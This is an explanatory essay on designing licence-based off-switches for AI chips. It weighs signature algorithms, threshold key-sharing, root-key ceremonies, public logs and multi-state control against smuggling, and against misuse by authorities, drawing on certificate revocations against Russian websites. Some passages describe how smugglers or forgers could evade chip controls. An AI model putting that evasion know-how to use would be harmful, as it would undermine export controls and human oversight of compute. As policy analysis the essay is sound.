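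On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch can't remove them. They don't affect the post-quantum standards, which the US standards agency NIST chose to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

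The statement doesn't name any algorithm, so it isn't evidence that a particular signature scheme has failed. Petrie's main design uses ECDSA, one of the most common schemes. The security newsletter *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that Chrome will stop accepting CA keys of a widely used ECDSA type on 15 March 2027. Chrome's change could be a precaution, and the newsletter notes that the companies have not revealed which algorithms are affected.

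The web can apparently retire a common type of key in a little over three months, but a chipmaker could not do this for a key fixed in silicon. If chips with off-switches became widespread between 2032 and 2034 and stayed in use for five years, their designers would have to choose an algorithm now that would still be safe in the late 2030s. The December discoveries suggest they should not rely on any single algorithm.

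The post-quantum standards are the obvious candidates, but their signatures are much longer. An ECDSA signature is 64 bytes, while the smallest version of ML-DSA, NIST's main new signature standard, has signatures of 2,420 bytes. A chip with 10,000 blocks would have to receive about 24 megabytes at each renewal instead of 640 kilobytes. The circuits for checking ML-DSA are also larger, so a chip might have room for fewer blocks. SLH-DSA, an alternative that relies only on hash functions, has signatures of at least 7,856 bytes.

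Researchers have also had less time to test newer algorithms. Martin reports that on 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the standards meant to replace today's encryption. That research concerns lattices, the kind of mathematics on which ML-DSA is based. Anthropic and OpenAI say in a joint statement that the weaknesses announced in December are unrelated to this research. The research doesn't show that ML-DSA is unsafe, but it is a reason not to base every block on lattices.

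### Several algorithms in one chip

Petrie's mix of block types could also protect a chip against a weak algorithm. Some blocks could use ECDSA and others a post-quantum signature. A third kind could use AES, a standard encryption method, with a secret 256-bit key shared with the authority. A forger would then have to produce valid licenses for every kind of block.

A thief has to break every algorithm because the chip needs a valid licence for every kind of block. The same requirement means the authority must never lose any of its keys. If it lost the key for one kind of block, those blocks would halt and the chip would be useless, even with valid licences for all the others.

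Suppose, for illustration, that each algorithm has a 5% chance of being broken during a chip's life, and that the authority has a 0.1% chance of losing each key. If all these events are independent, the probabilities are:

| What a block or chip requires | A forger can free chips | The authority is locked out |
|---|---|---|
| One algorithm | 5% | 0.1% |
| Three algorithms, all valid | 0.0125% | 0.3% |
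| Three algorithms, any two valid | 0.7% | 0.0003% |

Requiring all three makes forgery 400 times less likely but triples the risk of a lockout. Lawful owners may still be worse off, because a forger would let some smuggled chips run, while a lockout would stop every chip in the country.

Accepting any two of the three signatures reduces both risks compared with a single algorithm. However, Petrie's blocks work independently, so combining their votes would require a central circuit, and a smuggler could concentrate his attack on that. It would be safer for every block to check all three signatures itself, but each block would then be several times larger, and the chipmaker would probably have to use fewer of them.

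The choice is much easier for stop commands. Designers could require each command to carry valid signatures from all three algorithms, which would protect lawful owners even if one or two of the algorithms failed. If the authority lost a key, it could no longer stop chips, but no chip would stop by accident.

Using blocks that share secrets with the authority also gives the authority more to protect. With ECDSA, it needs only one 32-byte private key, which can be written on a sheet of paper and kept in a safe. With 1,000 AES blocks in each of a million chips, it would need a billion different keys, or 32 gigabytes. If the same number of blocks used no cryptography and stored 10,000 secret bits each, it would need 1.25 terabytes. The authority would have to keep these databases available for every renewal and add to them whenever the factory made more chips. A damaged record could permanently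 lock its chip. The factory that programs the secrets would also have to handle all of them, so a thief could try to steal them from the factory instead of the authority.

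## Can a lawful power to disable be misused?

An authority whose keys are safe can still use them to do harm, either on its government's orders or by its own choice. Certificate authorities revoked the certificates of sanctioned Russian organisations in 2022 and again in 2026, although nobody had stolen the certificates' keys. Most of the websites that lost their certificate authority in 2022 soon found another, but the owner of an AI chip with one authority's key built into its circuits could not switch to a different authority.

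People disagree about whether this was misuse, and many would say a sanctioned bank deserves to lose its certificate. But CAs introduced revocation to deal with stolen keys and mistakes, and governments could turn it into a sanction without changing the technology. A foreign buyer of AI chips could reasonably expect governments to repurpose an off-switch meant for use against smugglers in the same way.

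### Russian websites in 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and the US imposed sanctions on VTB, one of Russia's largest banks. DigiCert then revoked VTB's certificate. *«Соединение защищено»*, a set of slides by Smyshlyaev from the Russian security company CryptoPro, lists the central bank, Sberbank and the defence ministry among the others that lost certificates that year.

In *Where .ru?*, Jonker, Akiwate and colleagues (2022) studied how extensively CAs revoked certificates for sanctioned domains. They used public logs to find the certificates for 107 web domains on US or British sanctions lists, then checked which certificates still valid after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had been revoked by mid-May.

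| CA | Certificates for sanctioned domains | Revoked |
|---|---|---|
| DigiCert | 308 | 308 (100%) |
| Sectigo | 164 | 164 (100%) |
| GlobalSign | 905 | 23 (2.5%) |
| ZeroSSL | 82 | 2 (2.4%) |
| Let's Encrypt | About 16,000 | 196 (1.2%) |

DigiCert revoked everything and Let's Encrypt almost nothing, although both are American and subject to the same sanctions. The companies evidently had some choice in how to respond, though some of the revocations may have come from website owners trying out different CAs. Several companies went further than the sanctions lists. Six of the ten CAs that issued the most certificates for Russian domains stopped issuing them to anyone in Russia. In April the US Treasury exempted a range of internet services from the sanctions, but Jonker and colleagues saw no clear change in what the CAs did.

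A chipmaker that ran an off-switch might be just as cautious. It would risk large fines if it licensed a sanctioned company's chips, but would lose only a customer if it refused a harmless company.

The effect on the Russian web as a whole was small. CAs issued about 130,000 certificates a day for Russian domains before the invasion and about 115,000 a day afterwards. Let's Encrypt's share rose from 92% to 99%. Competition between CAs therefore protected the websites but left nearly all of them dependent on Let's Encrypt, an American charity.

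### GlobalSign changes its mind

In 2022 RU-CENTER, Russia's leading domain registrar, advised customers in sanctioned industries to buy certificates from GlobalSign, which belongs to a Japanese group. GlobalSign began revoking Russian certificates on 13 June 2026. The first wave affected 15,000 to 20,000 domains, according to market estimates. A second wave five days later affected about 310 domains belonging to 44 companies, including Rosneft and Gazprombank.

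Foreign CAs revoked about 11,000 certificates belonging to 1,300 Russian organisations between the summer and November, according to CNews' *Chrome и Firefox перестанут открывать еще 11 тысяч российских сайтов. Лишают SSL-сертификатов* (2026). One certificate can cover several domains, so this figure doesn't necessarily conflict with the estimates from June. GlobalSign had also told RU-CENTER to expect dozens more revocations.

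It isn't clear who decided to revoke the certificates. GlobalSign's Russian branch blamed new CA/Browser Forum rules that required certificate authorities to screen applicants against sanctions lists, according to TechRadar's *Russian websites could soon be easy pickings for hackers*. But Antipov, in *Нужно ли устанавливать сертификат Минцифры*, checked the forum's published requirements and found no rule against issuing certificates to Russian websites. He calls the revocations GlobalSign's own decision about how to comply with sanctions. His account is more convincing because GlobalSign is a Belgian company, as ServerNews' *Удостоверяющий центр GlobalSign начал отзыв EV-сертификатов у российских компаний, находящихся под санкциями* (2026) notes, and would have to follow EU sanctions whatever the forum's rules were. A customer who wanted to appeal would first have had to work out whether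 to approach the company, the forum or the EU.

Let's Encrypt was more selective. It refused a certificate for max.ru because a sanctioned organisation controlled the domain, but Antipov notes that Let's Encrypt still serves ordinary Russian people and companies.

### Why ICANN said no

ICANN, a non-profit in California, coordinates the internet's domain name system. On 28 February 2022, Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Fedorov (2022), asked it to revoke Russia's top-level domains (.ru, .рф and .su), help revoke the certificates for websites under them, and shut down the root name servers in Moscow and St Petersburg. He also planned to ask RIPE NCC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, to withdraw its Russian members' addresses.

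ICANN refused within days. Its reply, quoted in internetnews.me's *ICANN Refuses Ukrainian Request to Pull Russian Internet Domains* (2022), said that globally agreed policies did not provide for it to disconnect the domains unilaterally, and that doing so would have "devastating and permanent effects" on trust in the system. It also said that independent operators maintain the root servers, and that other organisations issue the certificates, which ICANN had no ability to revoke.

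ICANN could probably have removed .ru, because it manages the list of top-level domains and Verisign, another American organisation, publishes it. Only the rules prevented the removal, and people can change rules. Ukraine also wanted ICANN to revoke certificates, but ICANN did not have the power to do that.

ICANN also wrote that it had "no sanction-levying authority", in a passage Pisanty (2022) shared on a mailing list in *declaración Marby ICANN*. A chip authority set up to enforce export controls could hardly say this. It would have the power to disable chips and rules for using that power, so it could object only that a particular request was outside the rules.

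ICANN's refusal is also a fairly weak test of whether an authority can resist pressure. As a foreign government, Ukraine had no legal power over ICANN and could only ask. An order from the US government would have been much harder to refuse.

### Taking a single network offline

The networks that make up the internet announce to each other which blocks of addresses they can deliver data to. A network can announce someone else's block, by mistake or on purpose, and receive traffic meant for the real holder. The RPKI (Resource Public Key Infrastructure) is a system of certificates designed to prevent this. A regional registry such as RIPE NCC certifies an internet provider's addresses, and the provider certifies parts of its block for its customers. Each holder can then sign an authorisation that names the network allowed to announce its addresses.

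The designers of the RPKI assumed that attackers would be outsiders and the authorities would be honest. Cooper, Heilman and colleagues (2013), in *On the Risk of Misbehaving RPKI Authorities*, asked what an authority could do if somebody compromised it or a government coerced it. They used real address allocations to model how the system would look once most networks had joined it. In one of their examples, the American provider Sprint wants to cancel a single authorisation issued by its customer Continental Broadband:

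1. Continental Broadband has a certificate for 4,096 addresses and has issued five authorisations under it. One authorisation covers the whole block and the other four cover small parts of it.
2. Sprint could revoke the certificate, but this would cancel all five and probably cause an outcry.
3. Instead, Sprint replaces the certificate with one that leaves out 256 addresses in the middle of the block.
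4. The authorisation for the whole block now includes addresses that the certificate does not, so it is invalid. The other four don't overlap the gap and remain valid.

Sprint does not have to publish a revocation, and an observer could easily mistake the change for routine maintenance. If Sprint has also signed an authorisation for its own larger block, other networks will classify the victim's announcement as invalid. They then face much the same choice as between hard-fail and soft-fail. Networks that drop invalid announcements can no longer reach the victim's addresses, while those that still use them when they have no better route are less protected against hijacking.

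The victim may also be subject to different laws from the authority. Cooper and colleagues found that ARIN, the North American registry, could use its certification of Sprint to cancel authorisations in Europe and the Middle East. RIPE NCC, which is under Dutch law, could do the same in Asia and the Americas. A website could get a certificate from another CA, but in the RPKI only an authority higher in the same chain can certify the victim's addresses again.

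Chip licensing would resemble the RPKI more than the web's certificate system. All licences would come from one authority, many owners would be abroad, and the authority would need the power to refuse licences for individual chips to catch smugglers. That precision would also make misuse easier to hide. Stopping a million chips in an allied country would cause a diplomatic crisis within hours, but few people might notice if the authority refused licences for 200 chips that a foreign newspaper or opposition party relied on and claimed they had been smuggled.

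### The dispute over chips

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking features in exported chips but did not publish evidence of a backdoor.

Nvidia's chief security officer, Reber, replied a few days later in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He argues that good security has several layers, so that no single weakness can shut down a whole system, and that a kill switch would create such a weakness. Nvidia's GPUs are used in equipment such as CT scanners and air-traffic radar, so a hostile government that got hold of the switch could do great damage. He compares the switch to a remote control for a car's parking brake that the dealership keeps in case it decides the buyer shouldn't be driving.

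Reber also cites the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt phone calls. The government kept copies of the keys so that it could listen in, but it gave up the plan after researchers found flaws in the chip. But the best-known flaw supports a different objection from his. Each call carried a field that identified the key, and a checksum of only 16 bits protected that field. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that a user could find a false field the chip would accept by trying tens of thousands of values, and could then encrypt calls that the police could not read. The flaw made the government's access unreliable, much as blocking a stop command would make remote disabling unreliable.

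Castro's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, published in March 2024 by the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, makes the political case against two proposals for chip licences, including RAND's. He accepts that a licence could work against smuggling, but he thinks buyers everywhere, including close allies, would fear that Washington might shut down their data centres. American politicians should be able to understand this fear, because the US has worried that China could remotely disable cars on American roads and cranes in American ports.

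Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that checking a chip's location requires no power to disable it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that a chip with location-checking software would keep computing as before even if someone moved it. The location data would go to the company, which would tell the government only if it had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The Clipper chip, by contrast, used secret algorithms and gave the government access to private conversations.

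This is a good answer to the claim that the Act requires a kill switch, but it doesn't defend kill switches. A location check alone also leaves a smuggled chip running. Disabling could be limited to narrow grounds, such as theft or the smuggling that O'Gara and colleagues want to stop. But the same refusal stops a chip whether it is in a smuggler's warehouse or a lawful owner's data centre, so the limit depends on future governments keeping a promise to use the switch only on those grounds.

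Nvidia's position has weaknesses too. Reber accepts software that is optional and under the user's control, but since November 2026 Nvidia has been planning to require neoclouds to use its tracking tool. Chip owners already depend on firmware that Nvidia signs, and an update could add a licence check like Petrie's to some existing chips. So China's suspicion is not absurd, even if Nvidia is telling the truth about the chips it sells today.

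### Would buyers leave?

Castro predicts that American chipmakers would lose customers to foreign competitors. Russian websites offer a partial test of this prediction, because they had a domestic alternative after the Ministry of Digital Development set up its own certificate authority in March 2022.

Hardly any websites used Russia's state-run CA at first. Jonker and colleagues scanned the internet and found only 170 of its certificates in use by 15 May 2022, although other CAs had issued more than 800,000 for Russian domains in the same period. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because websites don't use every certificate that a CA issues. They also found little sign that Russian websites moved to domestic services before being forced to. Websites that lost one foreign CA usually switched to another.

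The main obstacle was that the major browsers did not accept the new root key. A bank that switched would lose customers who did not install the key themselves or use a Russian browser. Installing the key is also risky, because it allows the state's CA to vouch for false websites. EFF warned that the new CA "paves the way for a decade of digital surveillance". If the state also controls the network, it can intercept connections, though Antipov explains that the root key cannot decrypt anyone's traffic by itself.

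The state CA became more important in 2026, after GlobalSign's revocations. According to TechRadar, seven major Russian banks now use its certificates. Other organisations turned to the Greek CA HARICA and then to the Chinese CA TrustAsia, which made them dependent on another foreign company. In July, according to Meduza's *It's safe and it won't affect your device* (2026), the ministry was urging people to install its certificates, and users of Chrome, Safari and Edge could not open some Russian websites.

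Even so, Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service estimated in August that about 90% of the Russian market still used foreign certificates. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has reasons to stress Russian weaknesses, but the estimate is plausible. In June the data company IPinfo found, in a snapshot of about 165,000 Russian websites, that Let's Encrypt served 74% of them and GlobalSign 13%. The state CA's share may soon grow, because from March 2027 the Russian government will be able to decide where the CA's certificates are compulsory, including in finance.

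Other countries did not rush to set up their own CAs either. *Assessing SSL/TLS Certificate Centralization* (2025) found that American CAs still issued most certificates in both the EU and the BRICS countries, which include Russia, China, India and Brazil.

Users may accept a lot of political risk if the alternative is worse, as is probably the case for AI chips in 2026. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that China lacks the capacity to meet global demand. In June 2025 the US official in charge of export controls told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions. Huawei still makes far fewer than Nvidia. A cloud company in Brazil that wanted 100,000 Chinese chips would have to compete for them with China's own AI companies and adapt its software.

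But this comparison should use the early 2030s rather than 2026, because off-switches would not be widespread until then, and Chinese factories could be making many more chips by that time. Ansari warns that a few countries may dominate chipmaking for only about as long as it would take to develop and deploy the controls. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that broad export bans also encourage buyers to look elsewhere. An off-switch might therefore even keep some customers if it persuaded Washington to relax the bans.

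Governments may also act earlier than companies. In the weeks after the summons, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, although nobody had shown that it had a kill switch. The officials also wanted to help Chinese chipmakers, so fear of a shutdown was probably not their only motive. Still, a government that plans its armed forces' computing for the next ten years has more reason to worry about an American kill switch than a company that rents GPUs by the hour does.

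An authority also weakens its power by using it. Once DigiCert had revoked all its certificates for sanctioned Russian domains, it had none left to revoke. Chip owners could not switch suppliers as quickly as domain owners can switch certificate authorities, but they could buy their next generation of chips from someone else.

### Legal and technical limits

A law could restrict the authority to theft and diversion, require a warrant before it refuses a lawful owner, and give the owner notice and a right of appeal. These limits are flexible, and a judge, unlike a circuit, can consider why the authority wants to stop a chip. But they protect foreigners less well. Alegeus, which got the restraining order against DigiCert, was an American company suing in an American court. A cloud company in Malaysia would have to sue in the authority's country, where judges often defer to the government on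 national security. The legislature could also change the law later, and the change would apply to chips already sold and running abroad.

A technical limit is one that the authority cannot exceed even if its government orders it to. For stolen chips, designers could make the stop command require the registered owner's signature as well as the authority's, so that the authority could not act alone. *From the Consent of the Routed*, by Heilman, Cooper and colleagues, proposes something similar for the RPKI, where holders would have to consent to losing their addresses. Requiring the owner's signature would not work against smuggling, because the registered owner may be the smuggler's front company.

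The power to disable chips through expiring licences is harder to limit, because the authority can disable a chip by not renewing its licence. No circuit in the chip can force the authority to sign a new one. Designers can only decide what happens to a chip that doesn't get one.

Chip designers could, for example, fix a 90-day allowance in the circuits and have chips renew it every week. An owner who was refused renewal would then have at least 83 days to go to court, negotiate or move important work to other machines. Designers could also prevent chips from slowing to less than 20% of their normal speed. A country with a million chips that were refused renewal would keep the computing power of 200,000, which would be enough for many of its essential services but also for a frontier training run.

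| Limit | Who could remove it after the sale | What it costs enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted grounds in law | The legislature | Little, if the list covers the real threats |
| Warrant and notice | The legislature | Delay, and a warning to the holder |
| Owner's signature on a stop command | Nobody, if it is fixed in the circuits | The command works only against theft |
| 90-day allowance | Nobody, if it is fixed in the circuits | A refused holder can run for up to 90 days |
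| Minimum speed of 20% | Nobody, if it is fixed in the circuits | A refused holder keeps a fifth of the computing power |

The random nonces in one version of Petrie's off-switch also provide some protection against misuse, because they hide which chip a request comes from. A company refused authorization for political reasons could have a friendly company submit its nonces, just as a smuggler could. If the authority required permanent chip IDs to stop the smuggler, the refused company would lose this workaround too.

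## Does dividing and watching the authority solve the problem?

Designers can split an authority's signing key among several holders, so that no single government, company or thief can use it alone. This works very well against thefts and accidents that affect one holder at a time. It works less well against deliberate misuse, because each extra required signature makes a licence harder to forge but easier for a few holders to block. Public logs would expose some misuse, but they can't restart a chip that has been disabled.

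### Any three of five

In threshold signing, *n* people or organisations hold keys, and any *k* of them, but no fewer, can sign together. Petrie suggests using such a quorum to defend against the theft of licence keys.

The simplest version gives each holder a separate key pair. The chip stores all *n* public keys and counts signatures. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes the steps for a firmware update. The device hashes the new firmware, checks the signatures, counts each signer only once, and accepts the update as soon as it has *k* valid signatures.

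The holders can also share one private key. For *k* = 2, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder gets a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two holders can draw the line and read off the key, but one point alone doesn't narrow down the key, because a line can be drawn from it to any height on the axis. Larger values of *k* use curves that take more points to determine, such as a parabola for *k* = 3. Real systems use the same method with very large whole numbers. In more advanced schemes, each holder computes part of a signature without anyone reassembling the key, and the parts combine into an ordinary signature that a chip can check with one public key.

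A shared key would suit Petrie's off-switch better, because the factory fixes the public key in the circuits. If a country left the group, the others could divide the same key again among new members. But they could not make the departing country destroy its old share, and any *k* old shares would still work when combined.

### Forging a licence and blocking one

Suppose *m* holders refuse to sign a licence or can't be reached. The others cannot issue it if there are fewer than *k* of them left:

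*n* − *m* < *k*, or *m* ≥ *n* − *k* + 1.

So it takes *n* − *k* + 1 holders to block a licence, while a forger has to capture *k*. The two numbers always add up to

*k* + (*n* − *k* + 1) = *n* + 1.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the number of holders needed to block as *n* − *k*, which is one too few. If there are five holders (*n*) and three signatures are enough (*k*), two holders can refuse and the other three can still sign.

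The table shows the result for five holders, assuming that a thief has a 1% chance of stealing each key in a given year, each holder has a 5% chance of being unavailable when chips need licences, and all these events are independent.

| Signatures required | Holders needed to forge a licence | Holders needed to block one | Chance of forgery | Chance of blockage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 |
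| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 860 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 44 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 4 |

There are ten ways to choose three holders out of five, so the chance that a thief gets exactly three keys is 10 × 0.01³ × 0.99², or about 1 in 100,000. The chance that exactly three holders are unavailable is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 1 in 890. Adding the rarer cases of four or five unavailable holders brings the total to 1 in 860.

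Requiring signatures from three of five holders carries a much lower risk of both loss and theft than relying on a single key holder. Extra backup copies of a key reduce the risk of loss but increase the risk of theft. Requiring all five signatures would be a bad choice for licences, because lawful chips could not renew them if even one holder was missing.

For stop commands the roles are reversed. It takes *k* holders to disable a chip and *n* − *k* + 1 to prevent it. If the command needs four signatures out of five, any two holders can block it, whether they are protecting a lawful owner from the other three or protecting a smuggler. Someone who worried mainly about misuse of the power to disable chips would therefore choose a high *k* for stop commands and a low *k* for licences.

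### When the holders fail together

The odds in the table are too optimistic, because the holders would probably share some weaknesses. They might buy the same model of hardware security module, run the same software, or generate their keys by the same faulty procedure, as eMudhra did with its eight. If there is also a 0.1% chance each year that one flaw exposes all five keys, the chance of forgery is about 1 in 1,000 a year, whether a licence needs three signatures or five.

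Governments can create the same problem. If three of the five holders are companies in one country, a court there can give orders to all three. If the holders are states, a powerful one may be able to persuade two of its allies. Dividing the key would still help a holder under pressure, because it could truthfully say that it can't disable a chip alone. ICANN gave Ukraine a similar answer when it said that it couldn't revoke certificates.

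### The internet's root key

A divided key has protected the domain name system since 2010. The system translates names such as example.org into internet addresses, and an extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so that computers can detect false answers. A root key at the top signs the working keys that Verisign uses every day to sign the list of top-level domains.

IANA, the part of ICANN that manages this list, usually holds four key ceremonies a year, at sites in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. Each site has seven officers who don't work for ICANN or Verisign. The 14 current officers come from 13 countries, including Zimbabwe, Chile and Sri Lanka, and only one is American, according to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*. A ceremony goes roughly like this:

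1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign prepares a file with the public keys for the next quarter, as CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains.
2. The officers travel to the site. Each brings the key to a safe deposit box that contains a credential, such as a smartcard.
3. The officers insert three of the seven credentials into a hardware security module, one at a time, to activate the root key.
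4. The module signs Verisign's keys for the quarter, in slots of about ten days.
5. The officers report back to the internet community on whether everything went correctly, a duty listed in IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*.

Another seven people hold shares of the key that encrypts the backups, and any five of them can restore it. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) limits each signature to 21 days and forbids signatures that expire more than 180 days ahead, except in a disaster. The ceremony of 12 August 2026, for example, signed the keys for October to December.

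Signing ahead gives IANA time to deal with problems. On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in California, staff doing routine maintenance found that a security mechanism on one of the safes was not working. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) says that the safes held essential material, including the modules containing the key. Repairs began that Friday. Davies's *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* (2020) reports that by late Saturday workers had opened the safe and were fitting a new lock. The ceremony took place on 16 February (UTC), a little over three days late. Nobody lost service, because the internet did not need the new signatures until 1 April. IANA could also have moved the ceremony to Virginia.

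But signing ahead also delays the effect of any refusal. If every officer had resigned in protest the day after the August 2026 ceremony, the root would still have had valid signatures until the end of December. Chip licences involve the same tradeoff, since a longer licence tolerates longer outages but also lengthens the exposure window.

### Officers who could not travel

The pandemic was a harder test because the officers could no longer fly in for the next ceremony, due on 23 April 2020. Without that ceremony, DNSSEC checks would have started to fail in July, the trade blog Domain Incite reported.

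IANA could have used the key without the officers. According to ICANN slides (2020), the sites' design allows staff to do this in a disaster when fewer than the minimum number of officers are available, and staff had already drilled open the boxes of two officers who had resigned. João Luis Silva Damas, an officer at the time, thought staff would most likely force the boxes open, perhaps with a locksmith, while everyone else watched. Sergey Myasoedov objected on a mailing list that using the credentials without the officers present would "shatter confidence" in the model.

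In the end, four officers handed over their credentials to IANA staff, who acted for them while they took part remotely. Kühne reports on RIPE Labs that staff signed nine months of keys instead of three. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* shows that the next ceremony was not until February 2021, when another nine months of keys were signed.

So the officers can't really veto anything. Their credentials stay inside IANA's buildings, and the policy sets the same published PIN, 11223344, for every smartcard. They are mainly witnesses, and a ceremony without them would be hard to hide. IANA (2026) reports a sixteenth consecutive audit of the root key without exceptions. These safeguards are good protection against a dishonest employee or a secret signature, but they would be much weaker against an order from the US government, since both sites are in the United States.

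If states shared control of AI chips, each would presumably keep its key share on its own territory, out of the others' reach. Each would then have a real say, but if too many refused to sign, the others could not get the missing shares by drilling open a safe.

A chip authority also couldn't sign each licence at a ceremony. A million chips could need about 23,000 signatures a second, and nobody can sign a chip's random nonce before the chip generates it. The holders could meet twice a year to certify a working key, as the root officers do, and leave daily licensing to a server. But whoever ran the server could still refuse to license individual chips, so dividing the authority would not protect a lawful owner until the holders next met. To prevent that, each holder would have to run its own automatic server, and chips would need signatures from *k* of them at every renewal.

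The root key is also easier to replace than a key in a chip's circuits. IANA generated a new one in April 2024, published it well in advance, and switched to it on 11 October 2026. According to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), ICANN reported that the change went as planned, although it was looking into reports that some systems were affected. IANA will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

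### Certificate Transparency

The web relies on publicity even more than the root key does. After the DigiNotar break-in, Langley and other engineers at Google designed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. Before issuing a certificate, a CA sends a copy to several logs. Each log returns a signed promise to publish the copy, normally within 24 hours, and the CA attaches these promises to the certificate. Chrome has rejected new certificates without these promises since 2018. The bank can search the logs for its own address and find any certificate it didn't ask for.

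A log operator can't quietly delete an entry. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash is left, which it signs. Changing or deleting any entry would change this final hash. To prove that a certificate is in a log with a billion entries, the operator has to supply only about 30 hashes. The operator could still show different versions of the log to different people, so observers need to compare the final hashes they receive.

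In September 2015 Google's engineers found a google.com certificate in the logs that Google had not requested. Symantec, then one of the largest CAs, had created it during internal testing. The discovery led to others, and Google eventually removed Symantec's CA business from Chrome's list of trusted CAs. The logs made such certificates much harder to hide, but they did not stop Symantec from signing them.

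An owner has to search the logs to learn anything from them, and an attacker may need a false certificate for only a few hours. In the registry hijacks of September 2026, the logs helped investigators count the false certificates afterwards.

### Could a public log expose unfair refusals?

Certificate Transparency works because browsers reject certificates that are not in the logs. But refusing a licence produces no document for a chip to check, so an authority could hide a refusal by not replying.

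The owner could deal with this by making the request public. Suppose a newspaper's chips need new licences. The newspaper posts a hash of the chips' nonces in a log, and the authority has a day to post either a hash of the licences or a refusal with a reason. If it posts neither, anyone can see that the request is still open. The newspaper could not easily falsely claim it had been refused, since the authority could answer by issuing the licences.

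Such a log would make it much harder to refuse 200 chips without anyone noticing. It might also reveal a pattern, such as an authority refusing companies from one country five times as often as others. But it could not show whether the stated reason was true. An official could write "suspected smuggling" and keep the evidence secret. The chips would still stop when their licences ran out, unless a court or another key holder intervened.

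Many owners would also dislike the log. Cloud companies treat the size of their clusters as a trade secret, and armed forces would not publish theirs. Owners could use pseudonyms, but then outsiders could not compare how the authority treats different countries.

Logging licences would also help expose a stolen signing key. If chips accepted only logged licences, a thief who sold licences signed with the key would have to publish them in the log, and the authority would notice licences it had not issued. However, the log would then be another service whose failure could stop every lawful chip.

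Logs would work best for stop commands. Designers could make a chip obey a stop command only if the log showed it had been public for two days. If the authority saw a command it had not signed, it could warn owners to disconnect their chips before the command took effect. The two days' notice would also warn smugglers, but careful smugglers would block the command anyway.

### Control by several states

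The most developed ideas for dividing control over chips come from Petrie and colleagues, who proposed FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), the sealed enclosure with a second processor, in 2025. They suggest that a chip could need an operating licence from every government in a group, from a majority of them, or from any one of them.

If one signature is enough, a chip stops only when every government in the group refuses to sign. *International Security Applications* recommends this rule to prevent abuse. It is *k* = 1 in the earlier sum, which protects lawful owners most but also gives smugglers the most opportunities. With five governments and the table's odds, the chance of a blockage falls to about 1 in 3 million, but the chance that a thief gets a usable key rises to 1 in 20.

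Dividing the authority among several governments also works only if they agree about whom to stop. They might all refuse to license chips for a terrorist group. But if China were one of those governments, it could license any chip smuggled into China, so the US could not use the system for export controls. If only American allies shared the authority, a Malaysian cloud company would have some protection from Washington, but China would have no more reason to buy the chips than before.

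Requiring every government's signature creates the opposite problem. *International Security Applications* describes firmware updates that set the rules for chips and must be signed by all the major states or blocs involved. Each update lasts perhaps three months, after which the chip locks unless it has a new one. A single state could therefore threaten to lock every chip in the world by refusing to sign. The danger would be greatest if that state had secretly learned how to bypass the controls on its own chips.

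The proposed remedy lets some of the states extend the current update when the states can't all agree on a new one. If one state can sign an extension alone, it can do so secretly and keep using the old, looser rules in a hidden data centre after everyone else has moved to stricter ones. If an extension takes two of three blocs, two of them can together refuse to sign and make demands of the third. States could keep their signing keys in devices that number everything they sign, so that a secret extension would leave a gap or a conflict in the numbering, but the details still need research.

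A bigger group would be harder for any one state to dominate, but also slower. Since every member has to approve a new rule, the member least worried about a risk would in effect decide whether there was a rule against it.

States might also want proof that nobody had licensed a particular chip. For instance, a government could claim to have lost 10,000 chips and then run them in secret. A licence is itself proof that somebody issued it, but Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that it is harder to prove that nobody issued one. An inspector would need reliable records from every device that could have signed a licence.

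### Computing that nobody can switch off

Another approach is to limit what the key holders can do even when they all agree. Petrie and colleagues propose a permanent set of baseline rules for chips whose licences have expired. One rule could let a chip do anything as long as it belonged to a small cluster with a slow connection to the outside world. Another could permit programs that an authority had irrevocably approved, such as a specific AI model with its safeguards in place.

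This is more precise than slowing every chip to 20% of its normal speed. A hospital could keep running its approved scan-reading model at full speed, but a developer could not use the same chips for frontier training. If authorities approved the most popular models, many chips that only run models would hardly need licences. Refusing a developer's licence would then do less harm to bystanders, so officials would have less reason to hesitate.

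But nobody could reliably correct the baseline rules later. A loophole in them would last as long as the chips, and people might discover dangerous uses of a model years after an authority had permanently approved it. The hospital would also need new approval whenever it improved its model. *International Security Applications* expects baseline rules to be too difficult for the first versions of the technology. Petrie's simpler security blocks couldn't apply them at all, because they count operations without identifying their purpose.

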